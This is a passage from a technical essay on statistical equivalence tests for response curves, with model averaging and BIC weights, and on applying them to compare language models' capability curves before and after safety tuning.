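H1: d < ε  (they are less than ε apart everywhere).

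Drug researchers traditionally reduce each curve to one number, such as the area under it or its peak, and compare the numbers with TOST. Dette, Möllenhoff and colleagues (2018) warn in *Equivalence of regression curves* that this can mislead, because two very different curves can have similar areas or peaks.

An obvious way to test H0 is to calculate a 90% confidence interval for the gap at every dose and require all the intervals to lie between −ε and +ε. Gsteiger, Bretz and Liu proposed a method of this kind in 2011. It almost never leads to a false claim of equivalence, but it fails to detect many cases of true equivalence. In one simulation by Dette and colleagues, with 10 observations per group, a true distance of 0.5 and a margin of 1, this method detected equivalence 3.7% of the time, compared with 23.7% for their own test.

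Their test uses the estimated distance directly. The analyst fits a curve to each group and calculates d̂, the largest gap between the two curves. If d̂ is below ε, the analyst refits both curves under the condition that their largest gap is exactly ε, which gives the barely non-equivalent pair that best matches the data. The analyst then uses a parametric bootstrap, simulating several hundred data sets from this pair with as much random noise as the real data have, and calculates the largest gap for each. If the real d̂ is smaller than 95% of the simulated gaps, the analyst concludes equivalence, because curves that were truly ε apart would rarely produce such a small value.

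Dette and colleagues try this on a trial of 369 patients with irritable bowel syndrome, who received a placebo or one of four doses of a drug. They fit a straight line to the men's pain scores and a curve that levels off to the women's. The largest gap between the fitted curves, d̂, is 0.178, at the placebo dose. With a margin of 0.35, d̂ would have to be below 0.158, so the data do not show that men and women respond equivalently. With a margin of 0.4, the limit rises to 0.187, so the data do show equivalence.

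The test assumes that the shape of each curve is known. In this example, it uses the data to estimate the slope of the men's line, but it cannot detect that a line is the wrong shape. If the men's true curve also levels off, the straight line will give the wrong response at some doses, so d̂ may be wrong too.

### Averaging over several candidate shapes

Hagemann and Möllenhoff (2025), in *Overcoming Model Uncertainty*, drop this assumption by fitting several shapes and averaging them. An analyst could instead pick the best-fitting shape and treat it as known, but then a small change in the data can change which shape is picked and alter the result. Their application uses six shapes common in dose-response research.

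| Shape | Formula | Parameters | Typical form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | a + bx | 2 | straight line |
| Quadratic | a + bx + cx² | 3 | one bend, can rise and then fall |
| Emax | a + bx/(c + x) | 3 | rises fast, then levels off |
| Exponential | a + b(exp(x/c) − 1) | 3 | rises ever more steeply |
| Sigmoid emax | a + bxʰ/(cʰ + xʰ) | 4 | S-shaped |
| Beta | a + bK(x/s)ᵖ(1 − x/s)^q | 4 | rises to a peak, then falls |

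In the emax curve, b is the drug's greatest possible effect and c is the dose that gives half that effect. For the beta curve, the analyst fixes s in advance, and K is a scaling constant that depends on p and q.

The test has five steps:

1. Fit every candidate shape separately to each group's data.
2. Give each shape a weight that reflects how well it fits, and use the weights to average each group's fitted curves into one.
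3. Calculate d̂, the largest gap between the two averaged curves.
4. Simulate new data for both groups from the averaged curves, with normally distributed noise of the estimated size, and repeat steps 1 to 3 on the simulated data. After many repetitions, the standard deviation of the simulated distances serves as the standard error, SE.
5. Calculate the upper bound u = d̂ + 1.645·SE, and conclude equivalence if u is below ε.

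Suppose the margin is 1 and d̂ is 0.6. If the standard error is 0.2, the upper bound is 0.93 and the curves count as equivalent. If it is 0.3, the bound is 1.09 and they don't. The test needs only an upper bound because d cannot be negative.

Hagemann and Möllenhoff simulate directly from the fitted curves, whereas Dette and colleagues first force the curves to be ε apart. With six shapes for each of two groups, imposing that constraint would mean adjusting 38 parameters together, and every adjustment would also change the weights. Hagemann and Möllenhoff's method avoids that search and also gives a confidence bound for d.

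They considered other ways to calculate the bound, including taking the 95th percentile of the simulated distances. Hagemann's doctoral thesis, *Modeling techniques and statistical inference for multidimensional effects* (2025), gives the detailed results for curves of known shape. The type I error rate was at most 1.6% with the percentile bound and 4.4% with the bound in step 5, but the percentile bound had considerably less power. This is probably because noise tends to enlarge the largest gap between the curves. Even two identical curves will look somewhat different once fitted to noisy data, and simulating from those fitted curves enlarges the gap again.

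### How the weights work

The weights use the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC. For a shape with p parameters fitted to n observations,

BIC = p·ln(n) − 2ℓ,

where ℓ is the log-likelihood, which is higher the better the curve fits. A lower BIC is better, and the first term penalises shapes with more parameters, since they can fit noise more closely. The weight of shape k is

w_k = exp(−BIC_k/2) / Σ_j exp(−BIC_j/2).

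The following hypothetical example has three shapes and 50 observations. Only differences between BIC values matter, so it is easiest to first subtract the lowest one, 100, from all of them.

| Shape | Parameters | BIC | exp(−(BIC − 100)/2) | BIC weight | AIC weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | 102 | 0.368 | 23% | 8% |
| Emax | 3 | 100 | 1.000 | 63% | 58% |
| Sigmoid emax | 4 | 103 | 0.223 | 14% | 34% |

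The three numbers in the fourth column add up to 1.591, so the emax curve has a weight of 1/1.591, or 63%. If the linear, emax and sigmoid curves predict 72, 70 and 71 at some dose, the averaged curve predicts 70.6.

The last column uses the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which has the same form but a penalty of 2 for each parameter instead of ln(n). With 50 observations, ln(n) is 3.9, so AIC penalizes complicated shapes less, and here it more than doubles the weight of the sigmoid curve.

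*Overcoming model uncertainty* (2024), the preprint of Hagemann and Möllenhoff's paper, used AIC weights. They changed to BIC weights for the published version because their proof that the test is valid requires the averaged curves' estimation errors to approach a normal distribution as the sample grows. The proof requires this because the number 1.645 in step 5 comes from the normal distribution. Wang, Zhang, Wan and Zou proved in 2019 that BIC weights meet this requirement. With AIC weights, the errors are in general not normal, however large the sample.

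To see why, suppose the true curve is a straight line and the candidates are a line and a quadratic. The quadratic includes the line as a special case, so it always fits at least slightly better by chance. With AIC weights, the quadratic typically gets about 32% of the weight in any large sample, but the exact share varies randomly from sample to sample. The averaged curve is therefore a random mixture of two estimates, and its errors are not normal. With BIC weights, the quadratic's typical share is about 11% with 100 observations and 1.2% with 10,000. It shrinks toward zero as the sample grows, leaving only the straight-line estimate, whose errors are normal.

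The published version is also the better one to program the test from, because the preprint's formula for the weights omits the minus sign and so would give the most weight to the shape that fits worst.

### Wrong shapes and false claims of equivalence

Hagemann and Möllenhoff reused the simulations of Dette and colleagues. Each group had 10, 20 or 50 observations spread evenly over five doses (0, 1, 2, 3 and 4), and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5 or about 0.7. In the main scenario, one group followed an emax curve and the other an exponential curve, and the margin was 1. To measure the type I error rate, they set the true distance to 1, 1.25 or 1.5, so that any finding of equivalence was a mistake. When the distance is exactly 1, the largest gap between the curves is at a dose of about 1.5, where neither group has any observations, so the test relies on the fitted curves to estimate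 it.

When Hagemann and Möllenhoff fitted curves of the correct shapes, the type I error rate stayed below 5%. It reached 41.0% when they fitted an exponential curve to both groups and 18.7% when they fitted an emax curve to both. Swapping the two shapes raised the rate less, but still above 5%.

These errors became more common with more data, and both maximum rates occurred with 50 observations per group. An exponential curve cannot level off, so the best-fitting one for the emax group is nearly a straight line and misses the rise at low doses. With the published parameters, the best-fitting pair of exponential curves is only about 0.7 apart when the true distance is 1. In a small study, the standard error is large enough to keep the upper bound well above 1. As the sample grows, the standard error shrinks and the bound falls towards 0.7.

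When the test averaged the two shapes with BIC weights, its error rate exceeded 5% in only two of 36 settings and was never higher than 6.1%. Even this small excess may be chance, because Dette and colleagues used 1,000 simulation runs per setting. With that many runs, the observed rate for a test whose true error rate is 5% will often be anywhere from 3.6% to 6.4%.

This success depends on setting the weights from the data, because giving each shape a fixed weight of 50% raised the error rate about as much as using the wrong shapes did. Fixed weights produce normally distributed errors, as the proof requires, but half of each averaged curve comes from a shape that does not fit. The estimates therefore centre on the wrong curve, and more data cannot correct that.

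The same scenario gives the power when the curves really are equivalent. The figures below are for noise with a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Observations per group | Distance 0.75, shapes known | Distance 0.75, BIC average | Distance 0.5, shapes known | Distance 0.5, BIC average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15% | 17% | 25% | 32% |
| 20 | 25% | 28% | 43% | 51% |
| 50 | 46% | 51% | 82% | 85% |

In all 24 settings that Hagemann lists, the averaged test found equivalence more often than the test that used the correct shapes. Each averaged curve contains a little of the wrong shape, which probably makes the two groups look slightly more alike than they are. The same bias would explain why the type I error rate was also a little higher. The effect is much stronger with equal weights. At a distance of 0.75 and 50 observations per group, the equal-weights test found equivalence 94% of the time,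 against 46% with the correct shapes. But it also finds equivalence when the curves are too far apart, so its apparent power is no advantage.

### Curves that differ by a constant amount

In two further scenarios, the groups' curves have the same shape, but one is higher than the other by a constant amount. Both curves are emax in one scenario and exponential in the other, and the margin is 0.5. False claims of equivalence were very rare. With BIC weights, the highest type I error rate was 0.3% for the emax curves and 0.6% for the exponential ones. Equal weights also kept the rate low here, at no more than 1.1%.

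Assuming the wrong shapes now mainly reduced the test's power. When Hagemann and Möllenhoff fitted an exponential curve to just one of the two emax groups, the test never found equivalence, even when the true curves were identical. Emax and exponential curves bend in opposite directions, so they always differ somewhere. For the emax curves, BIC averaging had nearly the same power as assuming the correct shapes. For the exponential curves, it had notably less power than assuming the correct shapes, but much more than assuming one wrong shape.

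Hagemann and Möllenhoff show the power in these two scenarios only in graphs. Results from Dette and colleagues, who ran their own test on the same emax curves with the shape known, give a rough idea of its size. With noise of 0.5 and two identical curves, their test concluded that the curves were within 0.5 of each other 10.9% of the time with 10 observations per group, 17.8% with 20 and still only 45.7% with 50.

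### What the simulations leave untested

In every simulation, the test had only two candidate shapes, emax and exponential, and the true shape was one of them. An analyst with real data cannot count on the true shape being among the candidates. If every candidate is wrong, BIC weights will usually favour the one that fits least badly, and its share of the weight approaches 100% as the data grow. The test then behaves like one that assumes a single wrong shape, and the 41.0% error rate shows how often such a test can be wrong. The full set of six shapes is more flexible and should make this less likely, but Hagemann and Möllenhoff did not simulate it. None of the six can follow a curve with a sudden step or one that rises, falls and rises again.

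The simulations also cannot show that BIC weights are better than AIC weights. The emax and exponential shapes have three parameters each, so the penalties cancel out and the two kinds of weight are identical. Hagemann and Möllenhoff acknowledge that the case for BIC is theoretical. Comparing them in a simulation would require candidates with different numbers of parameters, such as a line, an emax curve and a sigmoid emax curve. With small samples, the heavier BIC penalty might make the results worse by favouring a line when the true curve bends.

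The simulations always used normally distributed noise that was independent between the two groups, but two language models answering the same benchmark questions produce paired, right-or-wrong data.

### When the largest gap is not normally distributed

BIC weights make the errors of the averaged curves normal in large samples, but the test also requires d̂, the maximum of many gaps, to be normal. Dette and colleagues proved that d̂ is approximately normal in large samples if only one dose has the largest true gap. If several doses share that gap, d̂ behaves like the largest of several correlated normal variables, which is not normal. Curves that differ by a constant amount are the extreme case, because every dose has the largest gap.

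The resulting error makes the test conservative. Suppose the true gap equals the margin at two doses, and the errors in the two estimated gaps are independent and equally large. The estimate d̂ is the larger of the two estimated gaps, so it is small only if both are small. Its standard deviation is about 0.83 times that of a single estimated gap. The upper bound in step 5 therefore falls below the margin only if both estimated gaps are at least 1.645 × 0.83 ≈ 1.36 standard errors too small. This happens about 0.8% of the time, rather than the intended 5%.

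Dette and colleagues found the same pattern with their bootstrap test. The rates below are for 50 observations per group and a true distance equal to the margin, where the type I error rate should ideally be 5%.

| Where the gap is largest | Type I error rate |
|---|---|
| at one dose | 5.1% to 5.9% |
| at two doses | 1.6% to 2.2% |
| at three doses | 0.1% to 0.4% |
| at every dose | 0.3% to 0.5% |

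This explains both why false claims were so rare in the scenarios with a constant difference and why the power was low. An evaluator who suspects that one curve is lower than the other by a small, constant amount will probably need much more data than a test at the 5% level would usually require.

The normal approximation also fails when the two curves are identical. The true distance is then zero, and d̂ cannot be negative, so any error makes it too large. A finding of equivalence cannot be false in this case, but the test loses power where an evaluator would most want it to succeed.

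### An application to mouse genes

Hagemann and Möllenhoff applied the test, with all six shapes, to data on two groups of mice. One group of 32 ate a standard diet, and the other group of 47 ate a high-fat "Western" diet. Researchers had killed the mice at different times over 45 weeks, with three to eight mice at each time, and measured how active each gene was. Hagemann and Möllenhoff tested whether activity over time followed the same curve on both diets for each of 1,000 highly active genes. Choosing shapes by hand would have meant inspecting 2,000 curves.

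Genes differ greatly in how much their activity varies, so Hagemann and Möllenhoff set each gene's margin to a fixed share of that gene's activity range. They then counted how many genes passed at the 5% level.

| Margin, as a share of the gene's range | Genes with equivalent curves, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5 |
| 20% | 50 |
| 25% | 85 |
| 30% | 147 |

They regard 20% and 25% as typical margins. Few genes passed, as they expected, because earlier work on the same mice had found large differences between the diets. The number of equivalent genes nearly triples when the margin widens from 20% to 30%, so the conclusion depends heavily on the margin.

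The weights varied widely, so no single shape would have suited all the genes. The linear and quadratic shapes had more weight for the standard diet, and the sigmoid emax and beta shapes had more for the Western diet. For many genes on the Western diet, one shape had almost all the weight.

The study shows that the method can handle thousands of curves, but it cannot show how often the test is right, because nobody knows which genes truly respond in the same way. Hagemann and Möllenhoff did not correct for testing 1,000 genes, since they were interested in each gene separately. If every gene's true distance were equal to its margin, about 50 would pass by mistake at the 5% level. The real number of mistakes is probably much lower, because most genes seem to differ by far more than the margin, but the list of 50 genes at the 20% margin may well contain some.

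The margins also depend on the data. Hagemann and Möllenhoff set each margin as a fixed percentage of the range of a gene's measured activity, so a gene whose activity changes a lot has a wide margin. If the Western diet strongly affects a gene, that effect widens the margin and makes the test more lenient. An evaluator who can state in advance how large a difference matters should use that number as the margin instead.

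The preprint reported lower counts, such as 37 genes instead of 50 at the 20% margin. The change from AIC to BIC weights may explain part of this difference but probably not all of it, because one gene's estimated distance rose from 0.847 in the preprint to 3.891 in the published paper.

### Measuring the area between the curves

The largest gap is a strict measure. If two curves agree almost everywhere but differ in one small region, they fail the test. Bastian, Dette and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing regression curves*, propose using the area between the curves instead,

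d₁ = ∫ |m₁(x) − m₂(x)| dx.

Dividing this area by the width of the range gives the average size of the gap. The formula ignores the sign of each gap, so gains in one part of the range cannot cancel losses in another, whereas they can in a difference between average scores. A large loss in a small region can still give a small average gap. For example, a loss of ten points over a tenth of the range, with no gap elsewhere, gives an average gap of one point.

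The area between two curves is hard to analyze mathematically because the absolute value has a sharp corner at zero, so the distribution of the estimated area depends on where the curves coincide. Bastian and colleagues first derived a confidence interval from a formula, but in simulations with 20 to 200 observations per group, their 95% intervals contained the true area only 62% to 86% of the time. Parametric bootstrap intervals contained it 94% to 100% of the time, but a test based on them had little power. With two identical emax curves, 50 observations per group and a margin of 1 for the area, the test found equivalence only 11.5% of the time. When they instead simulated from curves constrained to be exactly at the margin, as Dette and colleagues do, this rose to 45.5%.

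That is almost the same as the 45.7% that Dette and colleagues found for the largest gap with the same curves, noise and sample size. But an area of 1 over a range of four dose units allows an average gap of only 0.25, half the margin in the test of the largest gap. For curves that differ by a constant amount, the area test can therefore rule out a difference half as large with the same data.

Dette and colleagues also tested a third measure, the integral of the squared gap, which gives large gaps extra weight. They chose a margin that corresponds to a constant difference of 0.5, so the result is comparable with their test of the largest gap. For identical curves with 50 observations per group, the power was 98.4%, compared with 45.7% for the largest-gap test. By the usual formula, TOST on the two overall averages would have a power of about 99.9% with the same data and margin. A curve comparison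 therefore needs most of its extra data to rule out a large gap at every dose. An evaluator should collect the extra data if a loss in one region would matter to users, but can use far less if only the typical difference matters.

Hagemann and Möllenhoff developed model averaging only for the largest gap. To use it with the area, an analyst would have to combine the two methods and check the combined method's error rates by simulation.

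Other work extends the largest-gap test to several outcomes at once, such as whether a drug works and whether it is toxic. Hagemann describes a 2021 method by Möllenhoff, Dette and Bretz for two yes-or-no outcomes, which requires the curves for each outcome to pass separately and is too cautious in small samples. In 2024 he and three colleagues published an alternative that runs a single test on the largest gap across all outcomes. It has more power in small samples and can combine yes-or-no outcomes with continuous measurements, but it still assumes that the analyst knows the shape of every curve.

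## Capability curves measured on language models

Drug researchers plot a response against dose or time. With a language model, the evaluator has to choose what takes the place of the dose, and the choices lead to two designs.

In a two-curve design, the evaluator tests both models under the same range of conditions and plots a curve for each. The horizontal axis might be the number of tokens (words or parts of words) a model may write before it must answer, the number of attempts it gets, the length of the text before the question, or the difficulty of the questions.

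In a one-curve design, the evaluator varies the amount of safety tuning, such as the number of safety examples or training steps. The reference model has had no safety tuning, so its single score appears on the graph as a horizontal line. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) includes this kind of graph for ordinary fine-tuning, with accuracy after each of five passes through the training data and a dashed line for the unmodified model.

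Someone who is about to release a particular checkpoint needs only the two-curve comparison, which concerns one finished model that people will use in different ways. A one-curve comparison concerns how far a developer can take a training recipe before capability suffers.

### Curves over attempts and reasoning length

Researchers have measured many curves of pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a question is correct. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 49.8% on MATH500 with one attempt, then 65.4%, 78.2%, 84.6%, 90.0%, 92.8%, 93.8%, 95.0% and 95.4% as the number of attempts doubled repeatedly up to 256. These scores are close to an emax curve, which rises fast and then levels off. A rough fit by hand, −2 + 97k/(0.87 + k), comes within one percentage point of all nine. On AIME 2025,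 a harder mathematics competition, the same model rose from 0% to 53.3% and was still rising steeply at 256 attempts, so those data have no plateau to fit.

Such curves often cross when researchers compare a model before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers and rewards correct ones. This trains capability rather than safety, but the before-and-after comparison has the same form. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Yang (2026) tested four trained models and their base models on 1,060 competition problems, with 128 attempts per problem and a limit of 32,768 tokens per answer. The differences below are in percentage points, and a positive number means the trained model did better.

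| Trained model | One attempt | 128 attempts | Where the trained model first falls behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | between 11 and 61 attempts |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | between 12 and 63 attempts |
| AceReason-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | no loss established |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | no loss established |

The estimated gap between DeepScaleR and its base model changes sign at about 22 attempts. With enough problems, TOST at that number of attempts would correctly show the two models to be equivalent, although one is 7.6 points better with a single attempt and two points worse with 128.

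The trained model can also be behind with one attempt and ahead with many. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) compares base and trained models as agents, which work on a task over several rounds of interaction. In one category of tasks, the base model was slightly ahead with one attempt (36.3% against 33.5%), the curves crossed near four attempts, and the trained model was ahead with 64 attempts (81% against 77%).

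Yang traces the losses at many attempts to 2–3% of the problems. The base model could sometimes solve these, but the trained model almost never can, because its answers to each have converged on a single wrong one. The base model solved two problems from AIME 2024 equally often, in 14 of 128 attempts. The trained model, ProRL, solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. A problem that the base model solves 1% of the time adds almost nothing to its score for one attempt, but the model has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Losing such problems would therefore barely change the score on an ordinary benchmark run, which uses one answer per question.

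A comparison can also miss a difference if it stops at too few attempts. In a separate experiment, Yang trained four models with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method. All four fell behind their base model only at around 200 attempts, and they were still behind at 4,096.

The limit on reasoning length can change the result just as much. On a different set of 1,000 problems, DeepScaleR's advantage over its base model with one attempt was 19.1 points at a limit of 8,000 tokens, 8.3 points at 16,000 and 7.6 points at 32,000. The base model wrote longer answers, and 30.6% of them hit the 8,000-token limit, against 12.2% of DeepScaleR's. Unfinished answers counted as wrong. On programming problems, DeepScaleR and ProRL did better than their base model with one attempt at 8,000 tokens, but worse at 2,000 tokens, where they hit the limit more often.

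Safety tuning may well change the length of a model's reasoning too, especially if the safety examples contain very short reasoning, as DirectRefusal's do. A loss or a match found at one token limit therefore may not hold at another. The evaluations in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, for example, allowed 5,000 tokens for the reasoning and the answer together.

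Question difficulty is an awkward axis for a capability curve because it is usually measured by how often a model answers correctly. If the evaluator sorts questions by the reference model's results and then compares the two models using those same results, some questions will look easy only because the reference model was lucky, and the tuned model will seem to have become worse at them. The evaluator can avoid this by using half of the reference model's answers to each question for sorting and the other half for scoring.

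### Curves over the amount of safety tuning

One-curve studies usually have few points. The table shows accuracy in percent, in order of increasing safety tuning.

| Study and model | Amount of safety tuning | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | 0, 20,000 and 60,000 examples | 67.3, 67.3, 59.8 |
| Tan and colleagues, Qwen2-7B | 0, 20,000 and 60,000 examples | 79.5, 79.3, 71.0 |
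| Mou and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 0, 1, 2 and 3 rounds | 54.5, 53.3, 52.9, 44.7 |
| Mou and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 0, 1, 2 and 3 rounds | 70.4, 70.2, 70.2, 69.8 |

Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) averaged scores on 12 benchmarks in *Equilibrate RLHF*. The averages for both of their models stayed level up to 20,000 safety examples and then fell 7 to 9 points by 60,000. They mixed the safety examples with about 260,000 general ones, but the score at zero safety examples appears to come from the original model with no further training. Going from zero to the first safety examples therefore probably also added the general data, which could have masked an early loss.

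Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, trained models in three successive rounds, each on examples of new kinds of attack. The table shows accuracy on MMLU. The Llama model's accuracy fell by 1.6 points over the first two rounds and by 8.2 in the third, while the Qwen model's hardly changed. The Llama model's score on MATH500 rose from 45.8% to 47.6% over the three rounds, so the shape of the curve depends on both the model and the benchmark.

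Smaller amounts of data can do more damage. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, a 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning accuracy was 56.6% after training on 100 DirectRefusal examples and 16.4% after 600. These scores are probably for MATH500, where the model scored 81.4% before safety tuning and 10.2% after all 1,000 examples. The most interesting part of this curve may be below 100 examples, because just ten raised the model's average safety score from 38.3% to 89.3%. The paper doesn't report reasoning accuracy for that version.

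Yet Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, found that reasoning performance stayed stable after training on 100, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 safety examples. The results may differ because of the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. Zhang and colleagues recommend a rate of 0.000005 and found that higher rates markedly reduced reasoning performance. The DirectRefusal experiments used ten times the recommended rate.

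"Stable" also describes the results loosely. After 1,000 examples, all six versions of the 7-billion-parameter model scored 1.6 to 3.6 points lower on MATH500 than the original. Five of the six scored higher on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems but counts as much as MATH500 in the average.

These disagreements show a weakness of the one-curve design. The amount of safety data does not by itself determine the score, and every point on the curve is a separate training result with its own random variation. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* reports 16.4% for 600 examples in one experiment and 29.0% in another that appears to use the same setting. That difference is too large to come from the choice of 500 test questions. Mou and colleagues also trained the Llama model on their safety data all at once, and its MMLU score fell to 11.8%, compared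 with 44.7% after three rounds on what appears to be the same data.

Other studies show their curves only in graphs. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) finds that two models' scores decline gradually as the share of safety examples rises, but the scores measure how much the model's wording overlaps with a reference answer, not accuracy. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) tracks reasoning after each pass through the safety data. Training the whole model reduced reasoning performance, while LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters, largely preserved it.

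### Which of the six shapes fit

The emax shape suits scores that level off as a model gets more attempts. If b is negative, it can also describe a fast loss that slows down, as in the DirectRefusal examples. The quadratic and exponential shapes can fit a flat stretch followed by an accelerating decline. Only the quadratic and beta shapes can change direction, as some real curves do. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), the score for the largest number of attempts fell sharply over the first 160 training steps and then slowly rose.

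The sigmoid emax curve comes closest to a sudden collapse because a very large h makes it almost a step, but the data have to show where the step is. In Tan and colleagues' results for Llama-3-8B, the drop could come just after 20,000 examples or just before 60,000. At 40,000 examples, the true average could be as low as 59.8% or as high as 67.3%, while a quadratic through the three points gives 64.8%. Several three-parameter curves can pass through three points exactly, so their fit gives no reason to prefer one to another, and model averaging would only average guesses.

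### Adapting the test to benchmark answers

The test by Hagemann and Möllenhoff assumes independent errors of the same typical size at every dose. Benchmark answers differ in several ways.

All six shapes can predict impossible accuracies, below 0% or above 100%. An exponential curve fits Mou and colleagues' four MMLU scores for Llama to within one point, but it predicts a score of about −4% after a fourth round. The noise also depends on the accuracy. The standard deviation of a single right-or-wrong answer is 50 points at 50% accuracy, but only 22 points at 95%.

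A logistic curve solves both problems. The evaluator uses one of the six shapes as f(x) and calculates the accuracy as

p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−f(x))),

which always lies between 0 and 1. The evaluator then fits the curve with the binomial likelihood, the probability of the observed numbers of right and wrong answers. For questions with four options, where guessing gives 25%, the accuracy can be 0.25 + 0.75·p(x) instead. The gap between the models should still be in percentage points of accuracy, since the margin is in those units.

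The other difference is that both models answer the same questions, usually at every point on the axis. Treating the models' errors as independent normally makes the standard error of the gap too large, as it does for a single score. But treating the answers at different token limits as independent makes a fitted curve look more precise than it is, because if the tuned model gets a question wrong at 4,000 tokens, it will probably get it wrong at 8,000 too. The two mistakes have opposite effects, and the evaluator cannot tell in advance which will be larger.

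The remedy is to resample whole questions. The evaluator draws questions at random with replacement and, for each one, takes both models' answers at every point. They then refit all the shapes, recalculate the weights and find the largest gap. They repeat this many times and use the standard deviation of the largest gaps in place of the standard error in the published test. In a one-curve design, this correctly keeps the same reference answers in every comparison, but it doesn't capture the variation between training runs.

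Part of this repair has been tested in simulation. Yang gives each question one random weight and uses it for every number of attempts, which serves the same purpose as resampling whole questions. In 2,000 simulated data sets for each of four comparisons, the resulting 95% confidence bands contained the entire true difference curve 94.4% to 95.2% of the time. But these bands use the measured difference at each number of attempts rather than fitted shapes, so the simulations did not test the fitting.

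Hagemann and Möllenhoff say that the simulation step of their test can use other distributions, but they tested only the normal distribution. The 2021 method by Möllenhoff, Dette and Bretz handles yes-or-no outcomes but requires the curves' shapes to be known. A benchmark comparison would need averaged shapes fitted to paired right-or-wrong answers, and none of these studies validates that combination.

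It is also unclear how to calculate the BIC weights when questions are reused. If 1,000 questions each appear at five token limits, n in the BIC formula could be 1,000 or 5,000, and the likelihood treats related answers as independent. An evaluator would have to settle this by simulation before relying on the test.

### Testing each point or fitting a curve

Evaluators can often avoid these problems because they can measure every point they care about. They can run TOST at each point and claim equivalence only if all the tests pass. This rule requires no correction for multiple testing and no assumption about the curve's shape.

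For the number of attempts, one set of answers is enough for the whole curve. If a model answers a question N times and is right c times, the standard estimate of pass@k for that question is

1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k),

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from N. With one correct answer out of 128, the estimate is 0.8% for one attempt and 50% for 64. The evaluator can calculate this for every k up to 128 and has nothing to interpolate.

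Token limits are different because they can take thousands of values. Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 questions at five limits, each double the one before. The discordance is 8% at each limit, which gives a standard error of about 0.89 points, and the margin is ±2 points. For the curve, the evaluator spaces the limits evenly, since each is a doubling, and fits a straight line to each model's scores. The table assumes a correlation of 0.3 between the errors at any two limits. All the numbers are hypothetical, and the table's values are in percentage points.

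| Token limit | Observed difference | 90% interval, each limit alone | Difference between fitted lines | 90% interval, fitted lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | +0.2 | −1.3 to +1.7 | 0.0 | −1.2 to +1.3 |
| 2,000 | −0.4 | −1.9 to +1.1 | −0.1 | −1.2 to +0.9 |
| 4,000 | +0.1 | −1.4 to +1.6 | −0.3 | −1.2 to +0.7 |
| 8,000 | −0.9 | −2.4 to +0.6 | −0.4 | −1.5 to +0.6 |
| 16,000 | −0.3 | −1.8 to +1.2 | −0.6 | −1.8 to +0.7 |

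The separate tests do not show equivalence, because the interval at 8,000 tokens extends below −2, but the fitted lines show it at every limit and everywhere in between. Fitting uses all five results to estimate each difference, so the intervals are narrower. They narrow least at the ends of the range, where the standard error is still 85% as large as in the separate tests, partly because the same questions appear at every limit.

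The right answer depends on whether the loss of 0.9 points at 8,000 tokens is noise around a straight line. Suppose instead that the true difference is zero at four of the limits and −2.5 at 8,000 tokens, so the models are not equivalent. With unlimited questions, the fitted lines would show a loss of 0.75 points at 8,000 tokens and at most 1.0 anywhere. Quadratic curves would be little better, showing a loss of at most about 0.9. An equivalence test based on either shape, or on an average of the two, would almost always pass, while the separate test at 8,000 tokens would almost always fail.

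Asking more questions is the safer way to gain precision. With about 2,700 questions, the five separate tests would all pass at least 80% of the time if the models were equal. Adding questions also helps more than adding attempts at the same questions. Yang calculated the power to detect a loss in one comparison, using about half a million answers per model. The power was 88% with 4,000 problems and 128 attempts at each, but 49% with 1,000 problems and 512 attempts at each.

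Five separate tests support a claim about only the five token limits tested. To cover the limits in between, the evaluator has to assume that the gap changes little between neighboring points, or fit a curve. However, adding another limit is usually easy, because it only requires running the benchmark again.

Fitting a curve is more attractive in a one-curve design because each extra point needs another training run, but these studies also have the fewest points and the most sudden drops. A developer who is sure that more safety data can only reduce capability could run a non-inferiority test at the largest amount of data and apply the result to all smaller amounts. The training curve that fell and then recovered is a reason to check that assumption first.

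### A margin based on the range of scores

A curve test also needs a margin, and the 20% or 25% of the response range that Hagemann and Möllenhoff consider typical is too loose for accuracy. On a curve that rises from 40% to 80% accuracy, it would allow a loss of 8 to 10 points. On the MATH500 curve over attempts, which runs from 49.8% to 95.4%, it would allow a loss of 9.1 to 11.4 points. All of these margins are wider than both DeepScaleR's 7.6-point gain and its two-point loss.

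The rule also makes the margin depend on which conditions the evaluator chooses. Adding a token limit so low that both models score almost nothing stretches the range to nearly 80 points and doubles the margin. In a one-curve design, the damage itself widens the margin, just as a strong effect of diet does in the gene study. A fall from 81.4% to 10.2% on MATH500 gives a range of 71.2 points and so a margin of 17.8 points, a quarter of the range. But if safety tuning has almost no effect, the range is close to zero and no realistic benchmark could show equivalence. A margin fixed in percentage points avoids these problems.

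## Controlled experiments on what safety training costs

A margin in percentage points should be narrow enough to rule out the losses that safety tuning causes. The best evidence on the size of these losses comes from experiments that test the same model on the same benchmarks before and after safety tuning.

The idea of such a loss predates today's reasoning models. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, attribute the term "alignment tax" to OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT work, which covered human preferences in general, not just safety.

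### The Safety Tax experiments

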